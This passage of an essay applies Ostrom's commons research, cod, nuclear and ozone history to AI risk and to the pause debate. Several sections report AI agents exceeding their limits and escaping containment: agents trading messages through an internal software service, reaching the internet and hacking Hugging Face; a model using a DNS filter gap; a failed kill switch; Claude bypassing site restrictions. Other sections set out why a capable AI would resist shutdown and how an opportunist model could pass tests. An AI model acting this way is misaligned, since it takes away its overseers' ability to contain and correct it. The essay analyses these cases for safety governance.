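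The commons that survived were also unusually sheltered. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern observe in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local arrangements have sustained resources for centuries where communities were stable and outside forces did not interfere, but that they often fail when change is rapid. AI developers are not a stable community, and they are exposed to outside forces.

### A collapse with warnings

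People can also ignore a danger that gives them time to react. People had fished northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for almost five centuries when foreign trawlers drove the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Catches then fell sharply. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles and excluded most foreign fleets, which gave the fishery something close to a clear boundary.

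Government scientists then overestimated how well the stock was recovering. They relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which can hold up while the total number of fish falls because crews look for the densest schools. During the 1980s, inshore fishers complained that the cod were getting scarcer and smaller. By 1989 the scientists had revised their estimates, and their usual rule for a safe catch implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000.

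In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government expected the closure to last two years, but it did not reopen a commercial fishery until 2024, and then only a small one.

The fishery had many features that should have helped. The same people dealt with each other every year, the government could revise the quota annually, and warnings came well before the collapse. But officials in Ottawa made the rules, and the fishers who saw the decline first had little power to change them. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against Ostrom's principles, and may even support the ones about participation and monitoring. It is stronger evidence against relying on warnings. Ostrom contrasted the mixed record of commons with the Maine lobster fishery, which by 2008 was in better condition than a decade or two earlier.

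Warnings failed partly because they were ambiguous, as they would be in Barrett's model when nobody knows the threshold. Each year, the evidence was unclear enough to allow a hopeful reading, and acting on the gloomier one would have meant losing jobs. Developers will face the same temptation to choose the hopeful reading when they must decide whether a strange result in a safety test is a fluke or a sign of a real problem.

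Newfoundland survived even this collapse. Its people lost a way of life, but many crews switched to catching crab and shrimp, and the government paid for income support and retraining.

### One globe to experiment with

Separate communities can learn from each other's failures as well as their own. Ostrom and colleagues cited the grasslands where Mongolia, China and Russia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their tradition of moving between seasonal pastures, and about a tenth of its land there was degraded. Russia had imposed permanent settlements and state collectives, and about three-quarters of its land there was degraded. China tried collectives and later divided the pasture among households, and more than a third of its land there was degraded. A satellite image was enough to compare the results, although no one had planned this as an experiment.

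Ostrom and colleagues point out that parallel attempts to govern a commons make it much less likely that a whole region will fail at once, though they don't make any one community less likely to fail. If five valleys each have an independent 20 percent chance of ruining their pasture, the chance that all five pastures are ruined is about 0.03 percent. A single rule imposed on every valley could leave a 20 percent chance of losing all five.

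When one failure harms everyone, the same arithmetic means that adding independent developers raises the risk. If each of five AI developers had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 67 percent. Diversity protects the valleys because the hills between them keep one valley's mistake from damaging the next valley's grass. Developers can still try different safety methods in parallel, as long as a failed method does only local harm.

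Ostrom and colleagues were already worried about irreversible failure in 1999, when they listed "we have only one globe with which to experiment" among the special difficulties of global commons. People cannot leave a ruined planet as they once could leave a ruined local resource. The researchers added that rapid change makes learning by doing harder, because old lessons no longer fit, and that treaties need the consent of every government they bind, which lets some governments hold out for special privileges. They still thought local successes offered a starting point.

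In *Design principles for global commons* (2011), Paul Stern, a researcher at the US National Research Council, gave four reasons why people can't manage global commons by learning from direct experience. Some losses are permanent on a human timescale, so there is "no second chance". The systems are hard to understand. They are also changing, so past experience may mislead. And there is no second planet to compare with ours.

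Stern nevertheless judged that most of the eight principles could apply. The exception was clear boundaries, which mean little when the resource is the atmosphere. Other principles needed rewording. Ostrom wanted monitors to answer to the users, but Stern wanted them to be independent of the heaviest users and to answer to everyone affected. The heaviest users of a global commons often have the best information and a reason to understate the damage, which is also true of AI developers.

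Stern added four principles: invest in science, connect scientific analysis to public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several kinds of institution at once. The first two are meant to replace experience with research. They would have helped with the cod, since Stern warned that users facing uncertainty are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. Planning for change helps less, because it depends on new information arriving while there is still time to use it.

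One of his examples deals more directly with irreversibility. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for at least a thousand years, so some researchers have proposed that governments set a total emissions budget for about 40 years instead of a goal for a single future year. A budget limits the damage before anyone learns how much is too much. This works for carbon because scientists can roughly estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but no one can yet estimate the chance of catastrophe from a given quantity of computing power with similar confidence.

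*Generic Lessons about Risks* also adapts commons research to emerging technologies, but it cautions that the comparison is imperfect. People deplete a common resource by taking from it, whereas a new technology adds hazards, some of which may be unknowable until they happen.

### Nuclear weapons and the missing first failure

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) distinguishes rare catastrophes from the tragedy of the commons. Societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons if experience teaches them to act together, but people misjudge the danger of rare catastrophes because they have so little experience of them.

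Nuclear war between two armed states has never happened, so governments have had to learn from near misses. Several were alarmingly close:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a single switch appears to have prevented it.
- During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
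- In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the American warning system's live computers and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure.

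Governments learned from some of these scares. After the 1979 alarm, the US military built a separate testing site so that exercise data could not reach the live system again. That fixed one fault, but in June 1980 a failing computer chip caused another false warning of an attack.

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the organisations involved often learned too little from them, because the people responsible had reasons to hide mishaps or describe them as successes. Secrecy also stopped rivals from learning from each other. A farmer in Valencia could hear about a neighbour's offence within a week, but the outside world did not hear of Petrov's alarm until the 1990s.

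The two superpowers learned to restrain each other, but slowly. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct communications line and, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet test, and each side kept adding warheads to the missiles it was allowed. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

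The nuclear record shows that enemies can develop mutual restraint through repeated dealings, without first suffering a catastrophe. This is its most encouraging lesson for anyone who hopes to slow an AI race. But the most dangerous incidents happened while the nuclear powers were still learning restraint, and they had decades to learn it. Missiles were also fairly easy to count from space, which made arms control agreements possible.

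### Why survival proves little

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. There have been at least two nuclear powers since 1949, and they have not fought a nuclear war in the roughly 77 years since. If the chance of such a war had been 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been about 93 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 46 percent. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the one ten times higher. Someone who thought the two risks equally plausible in 1949 should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

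Nuclear near misses don't settle how reliable the safeguards were either. If ten incidents had each carried a 5 percent chance of leading to war, there would still have been about a 60 percent chance that none did. People can therefore read the same ten incidents as successes for the safeguards or as occasions when the safeguards were barely enough.

A further problem is that anyone looking back on a risk that could have killed everyone will find a record of survival, whether the risk was large or small. *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* (Heino, Proverbio and colleagues, 2024) describes a survivorship bias in which people who have never suffered ruin may dismiss the danger, although they would not be there to discuss it if ruin had come. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change estimates of the risk. It probably matters less for nuclear war, which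 many people would survive, than for extinction.

The argument applies more strongly to AI because the record is much shorter. A few years without a catastrophe are compatible with almost any level of risk, and the systems change every year, so one safe year is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

### Acting before the full damage

Governments have occasionally dealt with a global danger before most of the harm occurred. The clearest case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers had used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foams for decades. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

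By then, whole industries depended on CFCs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the general difficulty, which the historian David Collingridge made famous. While a technology is new, nobody knows its harms well enough to control it effectively, and by the time the harms are clear, it is usually so entrenched that control is expensive.

In March 1985 governments signed a framework agreement on ozone that contained no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no one had predicted. In September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After scientists established the cause, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries.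 Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century.

Several of Ostrom's mechanisms worked on a global scale in the Montreal Protocol. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this turned the problem into a coordination game, since staying out became costly once most others had joined. Members respond to a country's breach first with help, then with cautions, and finally by suspending its privileges. They can also detect breaches without the offender's consent. In 2018 scientists who sampled the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

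But the ozone hole gave governments a warning before the worst damage. It grew over several years above a continent with almost no inhabitants, and the damage was reversible. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a precedent for acting before the full damage occurs, but not for acting before there is any damage. Cooperation was also fairly easy, because a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. No government hoped to dominate the world by continuing to make CFCs after others had stopped.

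### Organisations that can't afford to learn by failing

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and the crews of American aircraft carriers avoid such accidents. They called these groups high-reliability organisations.

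The psychologist Karl Weick argued in 1987 that people in these organisations need substitutes for trial and error, because they can't contain the consequences of an error. The substitutes are imagination, stories, simulations and other people's experience. A carrier's crew, for instance, rehearses emergencies repeatedly, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing.

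Aviation has made the most systematic use of other people's experience. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA has run such a system since 1976, and pilots can report mistakes to it in confidence. They have less reason to fear punishment because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

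American nuclear power companies went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and discusses the results with the companies' chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that one more bad accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. The institute is a closer example of commons governance of a shared hazard than any shared pasture, but the companies created it only in response to an accident, which everyone survived.

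The main doubt about applying this research to AI is that all these organisations repeat a familiar activity. Air traffic controllers guide thousands of flights a day, so they can tell a normal day from a strange one, and a near miss resembles the crash it might have become. Simulator training also covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. The scientists who prepared the Castle Bravo test could have rehearsed it for a year without discovering their mistake about lithium.

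Competition is another difficulty. An AI developer has to worry that a rival will take its customers by training staff less, so it may cut the rehearsals that the navy, the air traffic controllers and the power companies of the 1980s relied on. Those organisations didn't face that pressure. Developers could still copy the reporting system, which is cheap and lets all of them learn from one company's near miss.

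### Which principles need a survivable failure

Some of Ostrom's principles require repeated dealings, some require visible damage or rule-breaking, and others require errors to be survivable so that users can correct bad rules. A possible terminal catastrophe removes only the last of these conditions. Developers can still deal with one another until it happens, and inspectors may be able to see a breach even when the danger itself is invisible.

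When a single failure could be terminal, monitoring therefore loses less of its value than one might expect, because it can catch violations before they do harm. A guard in Castellón fined a farmer for opening a gate out of turn, without waiting for crop damage. Fitting the rules to local conditions loses the most value, because villagers found the right rules through trial and error. The table applies this reasoning to all eight principles.

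| Principle | Repeated dealings? | Visible effects? | Survivable error? | What is left without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | Users must be visible | No | A list of who may do the dangerous work, although the danger reaches everyone |
| Rules fit local conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | A first guess from theory, tests and similar technologies, with a wide margin for error |
| Users can help change the rules | For later changes | To know what to change | For learning from mistakes | A say in the first set of rules, including for outsiders at risk |
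| Accountable monitoring | No | Breaches must be visible | No | Inspection of conduct before any harm occurs |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Breaches must be visible | Yes | Small penalties for minor breaches, and physical or legal barriers to the worst ones |
| Quick settlement of disputes | Helpful | Helpful | Unless work stops during the dispute | Fast rulings, with the risky work on hold until they come |
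| Right to organise | No | No | No | Developers' own rules, with a minimum standard from governments because outsiders share the danger |
| Nested layers | No | Helpful | For parallel experiments | Several layers of oversight that can catch each other's mistakes, but no parallel trials of the dangerous activity |

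## Whether AI failures will leave room to learn

When villagers in Törbel and Valencia wrote bad rules, they survived and could correct them. AI developers would lose that chance if an AI catastrophe were unrecoverable and people had learned too little from earlier, survivable failures to prevent it. Neither condition is enough alone. A plane crash is irreversible for the people it kills, but airlines have made crashes rare, partly by studying near misses. And if a disaster took everyone by surprise, its survivors could still learn a great deal from it.

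### Whether a catastrophe would be final

Extinction is permanent by definition, so the open question is which disasters AI could cause. People could rebuild after many of them. If criminals used AI to shut down a country's power grid or design a virus, the harm could be enormous, but engineers would repair the grid, and vaccines and immunity would probably slow the virus eventually.

Losing control of an AI system with aims of its own differs from a disaster such as an earthquake because the system could work against people's efforts to recover. It can't pursue its aims after someone switches it off, so a capable system has a reason to prevent that. It might copy itself to other computers, and it could respond to whatever people tried.

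But the system would still need electricity, chips and repairs, and people supply all of these today. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI was able to shut the swarm down, presumably because the agents still ran on computers it controlled. A system that had spread elsewhere, or that its owners depended on too heavily to switch off, would be harder to stop. The first premise is therefore plausible for a system that is far more capable than its overseers and no longer needs them, but it doesn't hold for AI disasters in general.

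### The single critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for the second premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its aims line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different sets of aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, a system with the wrong aims isn't capable enough to overpower people, so developers can find the fault and retrain it. In the second, the system is capable enough to stop them. Safety methods therefore have to work in the second period even though developers can test them only in the first.

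Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't reproduce the whole flight, and they can't reach the probe to fix it after launch. Space agencies have lost probes despite careful work by people who understood the physics, and AI developers understand their systems far less well.

How much a clean test record proves depends on whether a system with bad aims ever misjudges its chances of seizing control. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is an opportunist, which would seize control if it could succeed and otherwise behaves well. An opportunist that judges its chances perfectly passes every test in which it can't seize control, as a trustworthy model would, so a thousand such passes leave the estimate at 20 percent. But if an opportunist would misbehave by mistake in 5 percent of tests,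 60 clean tests lower the estimate to about 1 percent.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training language models on human judgements, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. He expects AI to speed up research dramatically before any system can overpower humanity. Developers could then study many systems just below the dangerous level, build small models with known faults to see whether their methods catch them, and use weaker systems to help check stronger ones.

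This dispute is only partly about how smoothly capability grows. Even if it grows in small steps, some system must be the first that could win. Small steps help because the last safe system then closely resembles the first dangerous one. Clara Collier objected in a 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's argument depends on a rapid jump in capability, which the book does little to defend.

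An invented example shows how much depends on the last step. A company builds five generations of AI, each three times as likely as the one before to do irreversible harm if it escapes.

| Generation | Chance that an escape is unrecoverable | Chance of escape if the company learns nothing | Chance of escape if lessons halve it each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 3% | 50% | 25% |
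| 3 | 9% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 27% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% | 3.1% |

If the company learns nothing, the chance of an unrecoverable escape over the five generations is about 52 percent. If every lesson carries over, it is about 6 percent. If the lessons work for four generations but fail on the fifth, whose chance of escape returns to 50 percent, the total is about 43 percent. The four generations of steady improvement would have looked like success but lowered the total risk by only about 9 percentage points.

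Christiano was optimistic about the science, but he warned that companies can build profitable AI products without solving the deeper problem, so failures may not force them to solve it until too late. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. AI systems that do safety research could reduce the time needed, but a race gives developers less time, so they may learn little from small steps if they take them too quickly.

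### OpenAI's two pauses

Until 2026, this argument relied mostly on analogies and small experiments. Then a leading developer lost control of its agents and stopped some of its training. A month after announcing repairs, it lost control of another agent.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. It had meant to keep the models off the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the models found they could write files to an internal service that supplied software components. Agents that were supposed to work separately used the service to exchange messages, and then to reach the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that they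 were looking for material that would help them complete the test.

The internal service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began a security response the next day. But it did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Thousands of agents had found a way out, and hundreds had joined the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI officials as "caught unaware".

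OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. ABC News described the pause as still to come, but Kahn dates it from late July. The pause was partial, as the company kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

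The hack was one of two reasons for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. So OpenAI slowed down partly because of a test result, before Astra had done any known harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules.

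The repairs did not hold for long. On September 20, a research model was practising searches on a stored copy of the web, without permission to access the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began investigating three minutes later. But stopping the run took two and a half hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

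OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It promised to resume only after confirming the repair and attacking its own system to find further gaps. The pause ended on October 1, after OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking.

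### What changed afterwards

While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October the company announced that it would end all internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

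OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the fuller system. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model safe. It has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

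OpenAI's central control room can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment, and output also stops if the control room fails. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero. The company also investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and any employee can propose an incident for publication.

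Some of this learning is measurable. In July, OpenAI took more than two weeks after the first signs of trouble to discover the attack. In September it noticed an escape within 15 minutes, and by November it had cut the time to stop a model from hours to seconds. The agents also behaved more like the clumsy opportunist than the perfect one, since they took forbidden actions that people could discover. This supports Christiano's expectation that weaker systems fail in informative ways.

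August's repairs left a gap that a model found in September, which supports the more pessimistic view. OpenAI can use its current models to search for more gaps, but they may miss ones that a stronger model would find. Nobody can count the failures that stayed hidden. Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, an episode that OpenAI had not reported.

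Most of the lessons also concerned networks and alarms. They would help against a stronger system only while isolation could contain it. None of the incidents showed how to give a model the right aims, which Yudkowsky and Soares think developers must do before isolation fails. OpenAI concedes that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard for its safety cases to match those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

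### Whether anyone else learned

OpenAI called the July incident a warning shot for itself and for the world. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their own models, although ABC News reports that only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the companies had given the models internet access, on purpose or by accident.

Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations after its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The measure is much like OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own incidents to learn from, so it isn't strong evidence that one company learned from another's mistake.

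Information about the failures did at least spread. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the July attack, and OpenAI published technical reports on both escapes. Rivals could study these reports within weeks, whereas the public learned of Petrov's false alarm only years later. A developer that read them would know to check its software supply service and its domain name filters. It would still have to spend time and money on the checks while its competitors pressed ahead.

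The incidents also changed what executives said. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, names the Hugging Face attack as one cause of the public alarm in September, when the heads of rival companies called for slower development. Martin also thinks each company feared that if it slowed down alone, the other would take advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. The incidents had made the danger clearer, but companies still had as much to lose by slowing down.

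Governments' response is harder to judge. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the US Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). The White House framework and accord of August and September came soon enough after the July attack that a connection is plausible. But small developers aren't allowed to read the framework, so they can't learn much from it.

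OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require stronger security across the industry, and recommends that they agree on safeguards now and strengthen them by "learning from experience". Ostrom would have recognised this method, which works as long as the failures are survivable. Many such failures occurred in 2026. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

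### Many tolerable steps

People may also lose control without any single failure to learn from, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, each company or government has a reason to switch, and one that refuses may fall behind its rivals. Ordinary people then gradually lose their bargaining power, even if no AI system ever disobeys its owner.

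One of their comparisons is with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil relies less on taxes and often gives less weight to what its citizens want. AI could put many governments in a similar position.

Each step might look sensible. OpenAI, for example, lets its staff use new models before the public can, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. It regards this as a large change in risk, but the arrangement is useful and the company can end it. Thousands of such arrangements across a whole economy would be much harder to end together, especially once nobody remembered how to do the work without AI.

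Commons users can usually correct gradual damage. Thinning grass in Törbel never took away a villager's vote, but gradual disempowerment would weaken the votes, strikes and spending power that people would need to reverse it, so they might see the trend clearly and still be less able to stop it each year.

This outcome is far from certain. People who own shares or land have some power even if they don't work, and they could use AI to defend their interests. Governments could also spread ownership of AI more widely while voters still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic and political losses would feed each other, because people with less money have less say over laws and then can't protect the money they have left. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen, or whether democracies would resist it. But if it did happen, a rule requiring developers to stop after the first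 serious failure might never apply.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI is changing faster than researchers can study its risks. Governments that act early on thin evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected when harm arrives. The report also notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety.

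Whether a government should act now or wait depends heavily on how likely a usable warning is. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, and it can prevent the danger with a rule that does 10 units of harm whenever it is imposed. If the government waits and the danger is real, a warning shot may do 5 units of harm and leave time to impose the rule. Without a warning, the catastrophe does 100 units of harm. Waiting then does less harm on average if the chance of a timely warning is above 59 percent. If the catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, the chance has to be above 96 percent.

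Those figures assume that the early rule works. If thin evidence gives it only an even chance of working, while a later rule would be reliable, waiting has the lower expected loss for the smaller catastrophe whenever there is any chance of a warning. For the larger one, the chance of a warning only has to exceed 46 percent. Poor evidence can therefore justify waiting, but only for someone who has grounds to expect a warning and expects people to act on it. People don't always do so. The Canadian government, for example, had years of warnings about its cod and did not act on them in time.

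A government can also prepare now and decide later. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", which means giving developers and governments the option to slow AI down if stronger evidence arrives. This should sacrifice less than stopping at once, and nobody has to settle today how dangerous the next system will be. But people have to build and test the brakes before they need them. In September 2026, OpenAI's kill switch failed even though its alarm worked.

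## Commitments and limits that must work before the first failure

A developer that can halt a model within seconds still has to decide to do so while its rivals carry on. Villagers sharing a commons could fine someone after they broke a rule, but nobody can fine a developer after a terminal catastrophe, so any restraint has to work beforehand. This is difficult because developers work in secret and AI advances faster than most negotiations. A developer that expects a lasting victory may also not care what its rivals could do to it later.

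### Trust in small instalments

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described one way to build trust without a court or a police force. Two people are each willing to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does the same, but whoever pays first may end up paying alone. If they split the money into many small payments and take turns, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small payment at a time. This turns a single deal into a repeated game, which recreates the condition that helped Ostrom's farmers cooperate.

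AI developers could agree to restraint in short, renewable periods, but this would do little to protect honest companies without fast monitoring. Suppose two companies agree not to train larger models for a year, and neither can check on the other until the year is over. An honest company could lose twelve months of progress to a cheat. If they renew the agreement every month and check each time, it can lose only one. But if each check takes three months, the honest company has four months at risk, and even daily renewals would only reduce that to about three.

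Faster progress also lets a cheat gain more each month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the research group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that pace, a cheat gains almost as much in four months as it once would have in eight.

Limits on nuclear testing have both failed and succeeded. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet government secretly prepared new tests and resumed in September 1961, setting off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest in history. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and eight weeks later the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The broken moratorium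 did limited harm because other countries detected the Soviet tests quickly and no series of tests could win the Cold War. A secret training run is harder to detect, and some developers believe a single run could decide the AI race.

The last step is a problem in any scheme where parties exchange small steps. Someone who knows that no more will follow loses nothing by withholding the last one, and a partner who foresees this may withhold the one before. It helps if nobody knows which step is the last, since cheating might then forfeit many profitable exchanges. But each new generation of AI may be worth more than the one before, and a step that could bring decisive victory is no longer small. Developers would therefore do better to start exchanging small steps well before anyone expects to win.

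### Pauses that end if nobody follows

In November 2026, writers on AI risk argued about whether a company should stop before its rivals do. The essayist Scott Alexander started the argument with "Against SURA" (SURA is short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop even if others continue, and that worried employees must resign. Alexander objects that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race goes on without them.

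Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He wants to keep open a Plan C, in which the most careful companies build the dangerous system first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. A careful company that stops alone gives up the lead that Plan C depends on.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied that Plan C amounts to racing. People who want their own country to dominate AI also say that the good side must get there first. The objection is serious because a careless company can still believe it is careful. If each of five companies considers itself the most responsible, Plan C gives all five a reason to hurry. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said that his first choice is a mutual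 pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. Decker argues that precautions take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that trailing companies would catch up during a pause. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes an immediate pause less valuable. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

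In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more modest kind of pause, in which a leading company stops training its most advanced models and moves the staff to safety research and products. The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

An invented example shows why a time limit helps. A company has a six-month lead and values each month of it as a month for safety work. If it pauses for three months and its rival ignores the pause, it loses three months of lead. If the rival joins, they extend the pause and each gain twelve months. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the rival's chance of joining is above 20 percent. A company that stopped indefinitely could lose its whole lead, so it would need a chance of at least one in three. These figures ignore any safety work done during the pause, which would make stopping more attractive,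 and Alexander's main fear, that a careless company ends up in front.

Irving thinks a company should stop first rather than promise to stop only if others do. Some people favour the conditional promise because it seems easier to make, but keeping it would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do. A company that stops first can define the pause to suit its own teams. It must still judge later whether anyone followed, but it could simplify that judgement by announcing a date on which training resumes unless there is clear evidence that others have stopped.

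Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that somebody should prepare for that. But he thinks moderate forms of SURA would probably help even then. The events of 2026 can't show whether he is right, because OpenAI's pauses were for repairs and did not test whether rivals would stop if invited to. Secrecy would weaken any such test, since a company could announce a pause and keep training.

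### What company policies say about rivals

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. Its April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax these requirements if it can confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

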